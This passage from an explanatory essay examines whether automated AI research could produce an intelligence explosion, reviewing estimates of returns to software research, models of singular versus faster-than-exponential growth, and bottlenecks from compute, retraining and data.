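Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI produced the estimates that most later work builds on. They took published figures for how quickly efficiency had improved in four kinds of software. As a proxy for research labour, they used OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, to count the authors who had published on each subject.

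They had only one average rate of improvement for each field, which is too little for ordinary curve-fitting. They therefore used Bayesian inference, in which a researcher starts with a range of possible values and narrows it in the light of the data. Their starting range was deliberately vague. It was centred on an *r* of 1, with a 90 per cent chance that the true value lay between 0.03 and 37.5. One observation per field narrowed it considerably:

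| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but three of the intervals extend below it.

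Far better records exist for the chess program Stockfish. Its developers measure how much each new version gains in playing strength, and Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into equivalent reductions in computing time. They measured research input by the number of tests run each day on proposed changes, and estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives this result more weight than the others because its data are better, and treats it as weak evidence against acceleration. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of testing would have given 2.4, so the choice of statistical method determined which side of the threshold the estimate fell on.

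The chess result is less discouraging for an explosion than it looks, because it implies a very gentle slowdown. The estimates of λ and β were 0.39 and 0.48. If Stockfish's improvements had supplied its research effort in the way the model assumes, each doubling would have taken about 6 per cent longer than the last. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the next would take about 1.8 times as long as the first.

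Eth and Davidson first adjusted these results upward. They reasoned that improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, multiply the gains in training efficiency and might double *r*. New capabilities that the efficiency figures miss might double it again, so their best guess was 1 to 4. They then cut the range to 0.5 to 2, because the past gains came while researchers had more and more hardware for experiments, and a software intelligence explosion would happen without that growth. All of these adjustments were judgements rather than measurements, and together they affect the estimate more than the data does.

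*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites a central value of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. It gives a probability of about 50 per cent that the software loop would accelerate by itself if people did nothing to slow it down. It raises the probability to about 75 per cent if AI also designed better chips, because AI's returns in that work would add to its returns in software.

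In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, again using publications as the proxy for labour. Their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the underlying exponents to get the 1.40 and 1.01 in their example. The 90 per cent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1, but the other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below it.

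These studies are not independent confirmations, because an error in their shared method would affect them all. Ho helped write the 2024 paper, the 2025 estimates use the same statistical approach and the same kind of proxy, and Eth and Davidson started from Epoch AI's results.

### What the estimates may get wrong

Computing power grew rapidly over the period covered by the AI data, so some of the apparent software progress may have depended on it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small ones with little. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would gain less from such discoveries. The measured *r* may therefore be much too high. If half of the measured growth in efficiency would not have happened on fixed hardware, an *r* of 1.39 would fall to about 0.7.

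Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that much of the measured gain may have come from a few such scale-dependent changes, which earlier analyses ignored. But it notes that some of those analyses used figures for software progress that were too low. Correcting that mistake would raise *r*, as would including the improvements made after a model's main training, which most estimates leave out.

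Counting authors could bias the estimate of *r* in either direction. The count leaves out researchers in other fields whose ideas have improved language models. The true *r* is higher than the estimate if research in those fields grew more slowly than the count, and lower if it grew faster. A field that expands quickly may also take in weaker or less experienced people, in which case the count overstates the growth in useful labour and the estimate is too low. Many of the people who build the leading models now work at companies that publish little, so the count could also miss much of the recent growth in effort, which would make the estimate too high.

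The value of 1.40 for λ is itself suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the usual assumption is that progress would at most double. A review of earlier studies that Erdil and colleagues cite found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, and their own estimate for chess was only 0.39. The high value probably comes from their method. They began by assigning half of the probability to values of λ above 1, and a single growth rate constrains the ratio of the exponents much more than either exponent alone. For computer vision, the 90 per cent interval for λ ran from 0.3 to 6.

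An error of this kind need not change *r*, so it doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate, but it does affect how soon. Keeping *r* the same and lowering λ to 1 lengthens Chan and colleagues' timetable from 17 months to 23, and the data cannot rule out much lower values of λ. Their timetable is best read as one illustration, and probably a fast one for the *r* they use.

The equation may also fail for an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested it only on growth of a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour many times over. Taken literally, the equation implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in an afternoon. But some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time to run, so the equation probably overstates how much a sudden, large increase in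 AI labour could achieve.

### More AI researchers or more intelligent ones

The model depends on better software (*A*) leading to more research (*E*). This is straightforward when *A* measures inference efficiency, the amount of work an AI can do with a given amount of compute, because doubling the efficiency allows twice as many copies to run. But the estimates for AI mostly concern training. The figures for computer vision measure how much compute it takes to train a system to a given standard, and those for reinforcement learning measure how much experience a system needs. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody knows whether the returns are similar for training and inference.

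More efficient training lets a laboratory build a more capable model with the same chips. To keep *E* proportional to *A*, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, an assumption they describe as potentially questionable. If research labour instead grew as *A*^*s*, where *s* = 1 is their assumption, progress would accelerate only if *r* were greater than 1/*s*. If doubling training efficiency raised research labour by 41 per cent, *s* would be 0.5 and *r* would have to exceed 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If it quadrupled research labour, *s* would be 2 and an *r* of just over 0.5 would be enough.

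*s* could be high, because, as Chan and colleagues observe, even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. A gain in ability could then be worth far more than the same proportional gain in numbers. But *s* could also be low, if research depends mainly on experiments that a cleverer researcher still has to wait for. Eth and Davidson avoid the problem by counting any improvement as a doubling of software if it increases the AI's research output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition makes *E* proportional to *A*, but nobody has measured *A* defined this way.

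Ord concludes that models which treat *A* as efficiency describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards this as a rough lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter, and would presumably choose whichever mix of improvements helped most.

The distinction matters for the third step of the combined argument, in which AI goes far beyond human ability. A laboratory could have an *r* well above 1 and end up with a billion copies of a researcher no more intelligent than the best human. The copies would do an enormous amount of work, and some of it would surely go into making their successors more intelligent. None of these studies estimates how much each doubling of that work would raise intelligence, which is a separate quantity from *r*.

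## How fast and how far self-improvement could run

When *r* is above 1 in the growth equation, software quality reaches infinity on a fixed date, which is called singular growth. In Chan and colleagues' example, that date is 19 months away. Progress can also keep accelerating without ever becoming singular. Which of these happens depends on how long each round of self-improvement takes, and the equation leaves that out.

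The table compares three quantities that start at 2 and double in the first year.

| Years from the start | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 1.9 | 7.5 | 13 | 40 |
| 1.99 | 7.9 | 16 | 400 |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | – |
| 5 | 64 | 4.3 billion | – |

The exponential quantity doubles every year. The quantity in the middle column squares itself every year, so it doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. Its growth rate rises without limit, but the quantity itself is finite at every date. The singular quantity is 4 divided by the number of years left until year 2, so it passes every finite number before then. After eighteen months, the three quantities are still fairly close.

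In the equation that economists usually use, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity, meaning that it becomes infinite in a finite time. This rules out the middle case, in which growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. Ord argues that this is an artefact of the equation's form. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after that. Someone relying on the usual equation would expect a singularity, but if the pattern continued there would never be one.

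### Solomonoff's example

The simplest story that ends in a singularity is Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which AI engineers design the computers they run on. If the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, speed reaches infinity at the end of year 4, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

After ten doublings, computers are about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and 34 hours remain. After twenty, they are about a million times as fast, and two minutes remain. The next doubling has to take one minute. To engineers thinking a million times faster, a minute would be like two years, which might be long enough to design a chip. But a factory would also have to make the chips, and someone would have to install them, within the same minute.

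The doublings need not shorten this quickly to produce a singularity. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who later improved the model, found that it is enough for speed to rise with the square of the generation's number. If the first generation takes two years, the second then takes half a year and the third about twelve weeks, and the total never exceeds 3.3 years. If speed rises only in proportion to the generation's number, the generations take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. More than 12,000 generations would fit into the first twenty years, but the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

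### Why the length of each round matters

Ord starts from the fact that improvement comes in rounds. A laboratory has to find better methods and train a model with them before it has a better AI researcher for the next round. If every round takes a year, the laboratory will have completed a finite number of rounds by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the AI's capability is also finite, however large the gains are. A loop that squared the AI's capability every year would produce the whole-year values in the middle column of the table.

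Shorter rounds do not change the conclusion if there is a minimum length. If no round can take less than an hour, there can be at most 8,784 of them in a year. Singular growth needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, and Ord proves that it happens only when two conditions hold together:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, as they do in Solomonoff's example. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradox of a runner who must cover infinitely many ever shorter distances.
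- The gains add up to an infinite total. They do not have to grow. Adding one unit of capability per round is enough, and so is adding 1, then ½, then ⅓, and so on.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for missing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the rounds take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, and each multiplies the AI's capability by 2 raised to the power of its current value. Growth never becomes singular, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no limit. In the second, growth does become singular even though the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to capability, because the rounds shorten slightly faster, with the *n*th taking 1/*n*^1.01 years.

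In practice, though, capability would grow far faster in the non-singular case. If it starts at 1, it rises to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after 25 months it is a number with 620 digits. The singular case takes just over a century to reach infinity, and halfway there it has added only about 70 units. Ord's theorem therefore settles what kind of curve an explosion could follow, but growth that isn't singular can still be fast.

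The theorem does show that generation time deserves close attention. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. But these improvements would probably soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Better training methods take months to produce results, and a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

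### Four phases

If each round of improvement takes some minimum time and makes the AI better by a constant percentage, an intelligence explosion would go through four phases, which Ord numbers from 0 to 3. In phase 0, people do the research and capability grows exponentially. In phase 1, AI does more and more of the work, the rounds get shorter, and growth is faster than exponential. In phase 2, the rounds cannot get any shorter, so growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate than in phase 0. In phase 3, growth slows and capability levels off as the AI approaches some limit.

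Suppose each round of self-improvement makes the AI 20 per cent better. If automation shortened the rounds from a year to a month, the AI would become almost nine times better each year instead of 20 per cent better, and its growth rate would then stay constant.

An observer in phase 1 could not tell from the curve alone that phase 2 was coming. Whether growth is singular depends on how progress responds to capability at every level the AI will ever reach, but measurements cover only the levels reached so far. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Likewise, an estimate of *r* above 1 is evidence of acceleration over the range the data cover, but much weaker evidence about what happens ten doublings later. Measurements are also noisy, and near the borderline a small error changes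 the forecast completely.

Safety may not depend on whether AI research keeps accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so a decade of progress would make algorithms about 59,000 times as efficient.

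### When only the measurement goes to infinity

Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything dramatic having to happen. Engineers often describe a machine's reliability by how long it runs between failures. Similarly, an AI that gets one task in a hundred wrong averages 100 tasks per mistake, and one that gets one in ten thousand wrong averages 10,000. If the second AI stopped making mistakes, its figure would be infinite, but its success rate would have risen only from 99.99 to 100 per cent.

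Ord thinks METR's "time horizon" behaves rather like this. It measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI models become unreliable at it. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's test, but it might still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new.

Computing efficiency has a similar weakness. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Even with unlimited compute, an AI trained this way might not get much better at work that has no clear way to be scored. So the AI could still be below human level at some things when a labour explosion ends.

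Chalmers's worry about the choice of scale is less serious for singular growth than for proportionality. A logarithmic scale can turn exponential growth into a straight line, but it cannot remove a singularity, because when a number goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

### An estimate of speed and size

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to put numbers on a software intelligence explosion in a 2025 study for Forethought. They imagine a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays the same. They then simulate what follows many times over, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from these ranges:

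| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The immediate speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in research labour because the extra researchers have no extra compute for their experiments. In the study's simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15 times. Five AI researchers surveyed gave an average estimate of about 10. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

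The distance to the limits is the least certain of the three. The estimate rests on the assumption that the first AI able to do all the research takes 10^28 calculations to train, about 10,000 times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. It also rests on a guess about how far AI could surpass the brain, since the brain sees little data for its size and spends much of its time on things irrelevant to AI research. The resulting range for the possible gain in training efficiency is 10^6-fold to 10^16-fold. The largest historical gain cited is a hundredfold, over three years.

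The simulations give a probability of about 60 per cent that the explosion compresses at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about 20 per cent that it compresses at least ten years into one. The probability of three years' progress within four months is about 40 per cent. For comparison, OpenAI released the first ChatGPT three years after GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs.

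In the median case, most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump. The study attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so software progress at eight times its old speed gives four years of overall progress in a year by itself. The feedback loop adds little, since each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. *r* also declines as the software approaches its limits, and falls below 1 a sixth of the way there. The 60 per cent figure therefore rests heavily on opinions about how much a sudden abundance of AI researchers would achieve. Ten years' progress in one year generally requires high returns and distant limits as well as the jump.

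It is harder to say how much more intelligent the AI would become. The study quotes a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for a millionfold increase in effective compute, which equals about six years of progress at the recent rate. Such an increase might turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts into 30 million that think four times as fast. Each would surpass top human experts by about three times as much as those experts surpass ordinary ones. This guess is one of the few attempts to convert compute into intelligence.

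Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect less progress than Davidson and Houlden do, doubting that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than about tenfold. But the median scenario in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, is faster than roughly 80 per cent of Davidson and Houlden's simulations. The simulations also leave out any pause for people to check what the AI is doing.

### Does retraining set a floor?

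Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that retraining would slow an explosion but not stop it, because better software can also shorten training. In early 2025 training a leading model took about three months, and if that stayed fixed, new generations could not arrive much faster. Suppose that software efficiency has to double five times before its rate of improvement doubles. The laboratory can use a sixth doubling to train an equally good model with half the compute, and so in half the time. The whole cycle then runs twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

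Retraining causes a greater delay in the most explosive scenarios. If one doubling of software would otherwise be enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would make it take two. The delay is also greater if full automation comes suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one of Forethought's simulations, software goes to infinity in 5 months without retraining. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days and 10 months if it lasts 30.

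Ord's argument for a floor is compatible with this over most of the range that matters. If training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, a tenfold speed-up requires cutting a 100-day run to 10 days. That seems achievable, and some improvements, such as better tools or cheaper inference, need no new training run. A thousandfold speed-up would require training a leading model in under two and a half hours. Somewhere between these speed-ups, a floor of the kind Ord expects would probably stop the acceleration. The floor might come early, because the 20 per cent estimate assumes that developers can spread the training calculations over many chips. The need to retrain is therefore a strong reason to doubt singular growth, but a weak reason to doubt that several years of progress could happen in one.

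### How fast a slow take-off would be

Under Christiano's definition, take-off is slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. Even a slow take-off would be extraordinarily fast. At its recent growth of about 3 per cent a year, the world economy takes 23 years to double, and China's economy took about seven years when it grew at around 10 per cent a year in its fastest decades.

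A four-year doubling of world output followed immediately by a one-year doubling would still count as slow. Output would quadruple in five years, compared with 47 years at 3 per cent annual growth. The definition guarantees some warning, since four years of extraordinary growth would come before the most extreme phase, but people might get no more warning than that.

Christiano's test measures economic output, so its result can differ from that of a test of AI capability. A laboratory might make ten years of AI progress in one year while world output hardly changed, because factories, hospitals and governments take time to adopt new technology. That take-off would be fast in terms of AI capability but could still turn out to be slow in terms of output.

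### Where it would stop

An explosion would end at whichever ceiling it reached first. Ord lists several that could come before the limit of intelligence itself, which discussions of superintelligence often assume would be the end point. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible mind. Training data could also run short, since text written by people contains little about some subjects. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* says that an AI beyond human level would have to produce training data better than any that people can supply. It predicts that this would slow the explosion but not stop it, because AI models already generate some data of superhuman quality by trial and error.

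The physical limits on computing are far off. Genewein and colleagues mention the speed of light, which limits how quickly the parts of a large computer can communicate, and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, which is far less than today's chips use. Neither is a reason to expect a ceiling near human intelligence. They think it unlikely that AI would level off there, at least if many systems worked together, because AI systems can be copied, sped up and made to share what they have learned in ways that brains cannot.

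Computational complexity, the study of how much calculation a problem requires, might seem to offer firmer limits. Genewein and colleagues say that perfect chess would require searching more possible games than any computer could. They also note that more computing power helps little with "NP-hard" problems. A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving at most three of the choices. If a computer tries every combination, each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more choices in the same time.

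In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms, found by AI systems, that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture from 1999 that the work needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of choices. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the new algorithms are only slightly better than exponential, so the practical barrier has hardly changed. A weaker conjecture from 1990 is still plausible and supports many of the same conclusions about which problems are hard.

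The algorithms are also useless on problems of any realistic size. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's method and calculated how large a problem must be before the method overtakes the best earlier ones. For counting the solutions of a problem with as many conditions as choices, the threshold is about 2^420 conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated threshold is 2^(8.6 billion) choices.

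Genewein and colleagues' examples therefore still stand, but the episode is a reason to be cautious about relying on them, because researchers had built on the refuted hypothesis for 27 years. The belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution is also unproved, and no theorem rules out a shortcut to perfect play on an ordinary chessboard. Some limits are safe because mathematicians have proved them. For example, no program can determine whether every other program will ever finish running.

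A real limit may also make little practical difference. Chess programs beat every human player without playing perfectly, and good approximations exist for many problems that are too hard to solve exactly. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues doubt that complexity theory is much help in predicting whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate.

Experiments in the physical world are a more immediate constraint. A trial that tests whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years takes five years, however intelligent the scientists are. Simulation can replace some experiments, but Genewein and colleagues doubt that it can be precise enough for living organisms, the weather or whole economies. AI research is less constrained because its experiments run on computers, but a researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish.

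## What could hold the feedback loop back

The growth equation treats research labour as the only input to research, but a laboratory also needs chips to test ideas on, data to train with, and some way of telling good results from bad ones. If AI supplied a million extra researchers and nothing else, the gain would depend on how well they could make up for shortages of these other inputs.

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is little use without more of the other, and substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Drivers and taxis are almost perfect complements, since extra drivers without cars carry no more passengers. In AI research, the two inputs are labour, human or artificial, and compute for experiments. Labour can partly substitute for compute, because researchers can plan experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones, but they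 still need some compute to run them.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), puts a number on this. At 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions. Below 1 they are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. A standard formula for the research effort that labour *L* and compute *K* produce together is:

effort = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The halves give both inputs equal weight, and when σ is 1 the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The table shows how effort, starting at 1, changes when labour grows but compute doesn't.

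| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| Millionfold | 2.0 | 88 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

Whenever σ is below 1, adding labour can raise effort only up to a ceiling. When σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 2, so even a million times as much labour can at most double effort. When σ is 0.9, the ceiling is 512, which would hardly be a bottleneck for a long time.

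### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the growth equation. They then worked out when a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would keep accelerating:

- If σ is above 1, *r* has to be above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in the formula. With equal weights *r* must be above 2, which is higher than the central estimates for AI software.
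- If σ is below 1, no value of *r* is high enough. Acceleration could continue only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could cause an explosion without AI's help.

These conditions concern acceleration that sustains itself, but a single large jump is easier to get. In Davidson and Houlden's example, a company's research labour grows 900-fold overnight. Its research effort would grow 16-fold if σ were 0.9, but would only double if σ were 0.5.

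To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per researcher. If wages double relative to the price of compute, σ is 1 if compute per employee also doubles and 2 if it quadruples. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

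They analysed these data in two ways and got opposite answers. When they treated compute itself as the input, σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean fixed proportions.

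The answers differ because the price of a calculation fell steeply while the size of the largest training runs grew even faster. Calculations therefore became cheaper relative to wages, but a near-full-size experiment became more expensive. In both versions, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. When buyers spend a growing share on something as it gets cheaper, they are substituting it for something else, but when they do so as it gets more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

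Neither estimate is solid. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts experiments at 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. An error in the assumed ratio would distort the two results only if the true ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu concede that the second result could be badly wrong because their assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, which means the regression in effect measures only changes in headcount.

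The first estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. There is also a statistical reason to distrust the first version: if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely.

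So the dispute is over how large an experiment has to be to teach researchers something useful. Suppose a laboratory sets aside enough compute for one full-size training run. If experiments a thousandth of that size are reliable guides, it can run a thousand of them. If the largest runs then grow tenfold and useful experiments have to grow with them, the same compute will cover only a hundred. More efficient algorithms don't help in that case, because they cut the compute needed for experiments and full-size runs by the same factor. AI systems doing research could still learn enough from smaller experiments if they became better than people at predicting large-scale results from them, but Whitfill and Wu's model holds that skill constant.

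The largest training runs don't always grow. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Continuing the earlier trend of growth would have taken about 10^27 calculations and used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and serving customers.

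### Gains that appear only at large scale

Compute could hold research back in another way if a better algorithm needs a large training run before it shows much benefit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced components of a small modern model with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, brought the total to about 76 times.

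They then trained models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew from about 8-fold at a lenient performance target to 29-fold at a stricter one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, or nearly twelve doublings. More than ten of those doublings came from just two changes, the transformer and a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Both bring larger gains in larger runs. This is hard to reconcile with Genewein and colleagues' picture of many small changes adding up.

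The dependence of algorithmic gains on scale also makes the usual measurements of progress misleading. If a laboratory adopted the transformer, invented nothing afterwards and bought more chips every year, its algorithms would still seem to improve every year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, the same series of models improves by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. If compute stopped growing, this apparent progress would stop too. New discoveries might also become harder, because a design that looks mediocre in a small test could perform best at full scale.

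The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scales, but suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have strong reason to look for algorithms that improve small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows whether such algorithms are as plentiful as those that suit large runs, and Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results are not encouraging.

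### Progress without much larger training runs

Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 suggest the opposite. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed on the old trend.

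Some of the gains came after pretraining. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that, according to Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. Reinforcement learning, the later training on tasks with checkable answers, can greatly raise ability without any improvement in pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues left it out of their study, so their results can't rule out continued progress from reinforcement learning.

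In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. But he also says that compute remains an important foundation for research. A company can keep its final training runs modest while using far more chips to discover how to do them well. Anthropic's figures are therefore good evidence that better models don't require ever larger final runs, but not that research would keep its pace with a fixed supply of experimental compute, because no leading laboratory has had to work under that limit.

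OpenAI reports that its pretraining improved much faster in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

### Data, difficult tasks and slow checks

Part of what looks like algorithmic progress may be better data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, thinks better data accounts for most of it. If he is right, the feedback loop depends on a continuing supply of better data. Filtering junk out of text from the internet is probably a one-time gain. Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the web datasets in one large comparison were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, though the best new one reportedly gave a tenfold gain. Tasks for reinforcement learning are a more promising source, since AI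 can help write them and programs can often grade the answers.

Some research tasks may also take longer to automate than others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Greater efficiency lets AI do more work on the tasks it can already do, but it doesn't enable AI to do the remaining tasks.

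How much the leftover tasks matter depends on how fast their share of the work shrinks. Thorstad's tenfold limit applies when nobody can speed up a tenth of the process. If that part shrinks to a twentieth, the limit rises to twentyfold. The bottleneck could last for years or shrink several times in a year, and we can't tell which from measuring today's share.

The last tasks to be automated will probably be those where checking an answer takes a lot of resources. An AI can measure within seconds whether a change makes code faster, but it may need a large training run to learn whether a new model design is good. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources. Compute therefore remains a constraint, because the more demanding checks use chips that other experiments need.

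### Narrow gains and growth spurts

If AI improves fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check, the loop could speed up without producing AI that is much better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help optimise algorithms, from *broad* ones, useful across the economy. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop to continue. Broad ones could lag far behind if the relevant data were scarce. This would be an example of what Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle.

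They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend to software, games and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. This fits OpenAI's recent experience in mathematics, where its models began answering long-standing open questions one after another after an upgrade.

A narrow acceleration would be enough for the second step of the combined argument but not for the third, in which AI far exceeds human ability in nearly everything. It could still lead to the third step indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while optimizing for benchmark scores, discovers how to make AI learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. That discovery would quickly improve broad abilities as well.

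The loop could also stall if AI can improve only part of what goes into training a model. Suppose training involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5, and no further improvement can bring it below 50. The σ = 0.5 column of the table follows the same arithmetic. Progress is rapid at first and then almost stops, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

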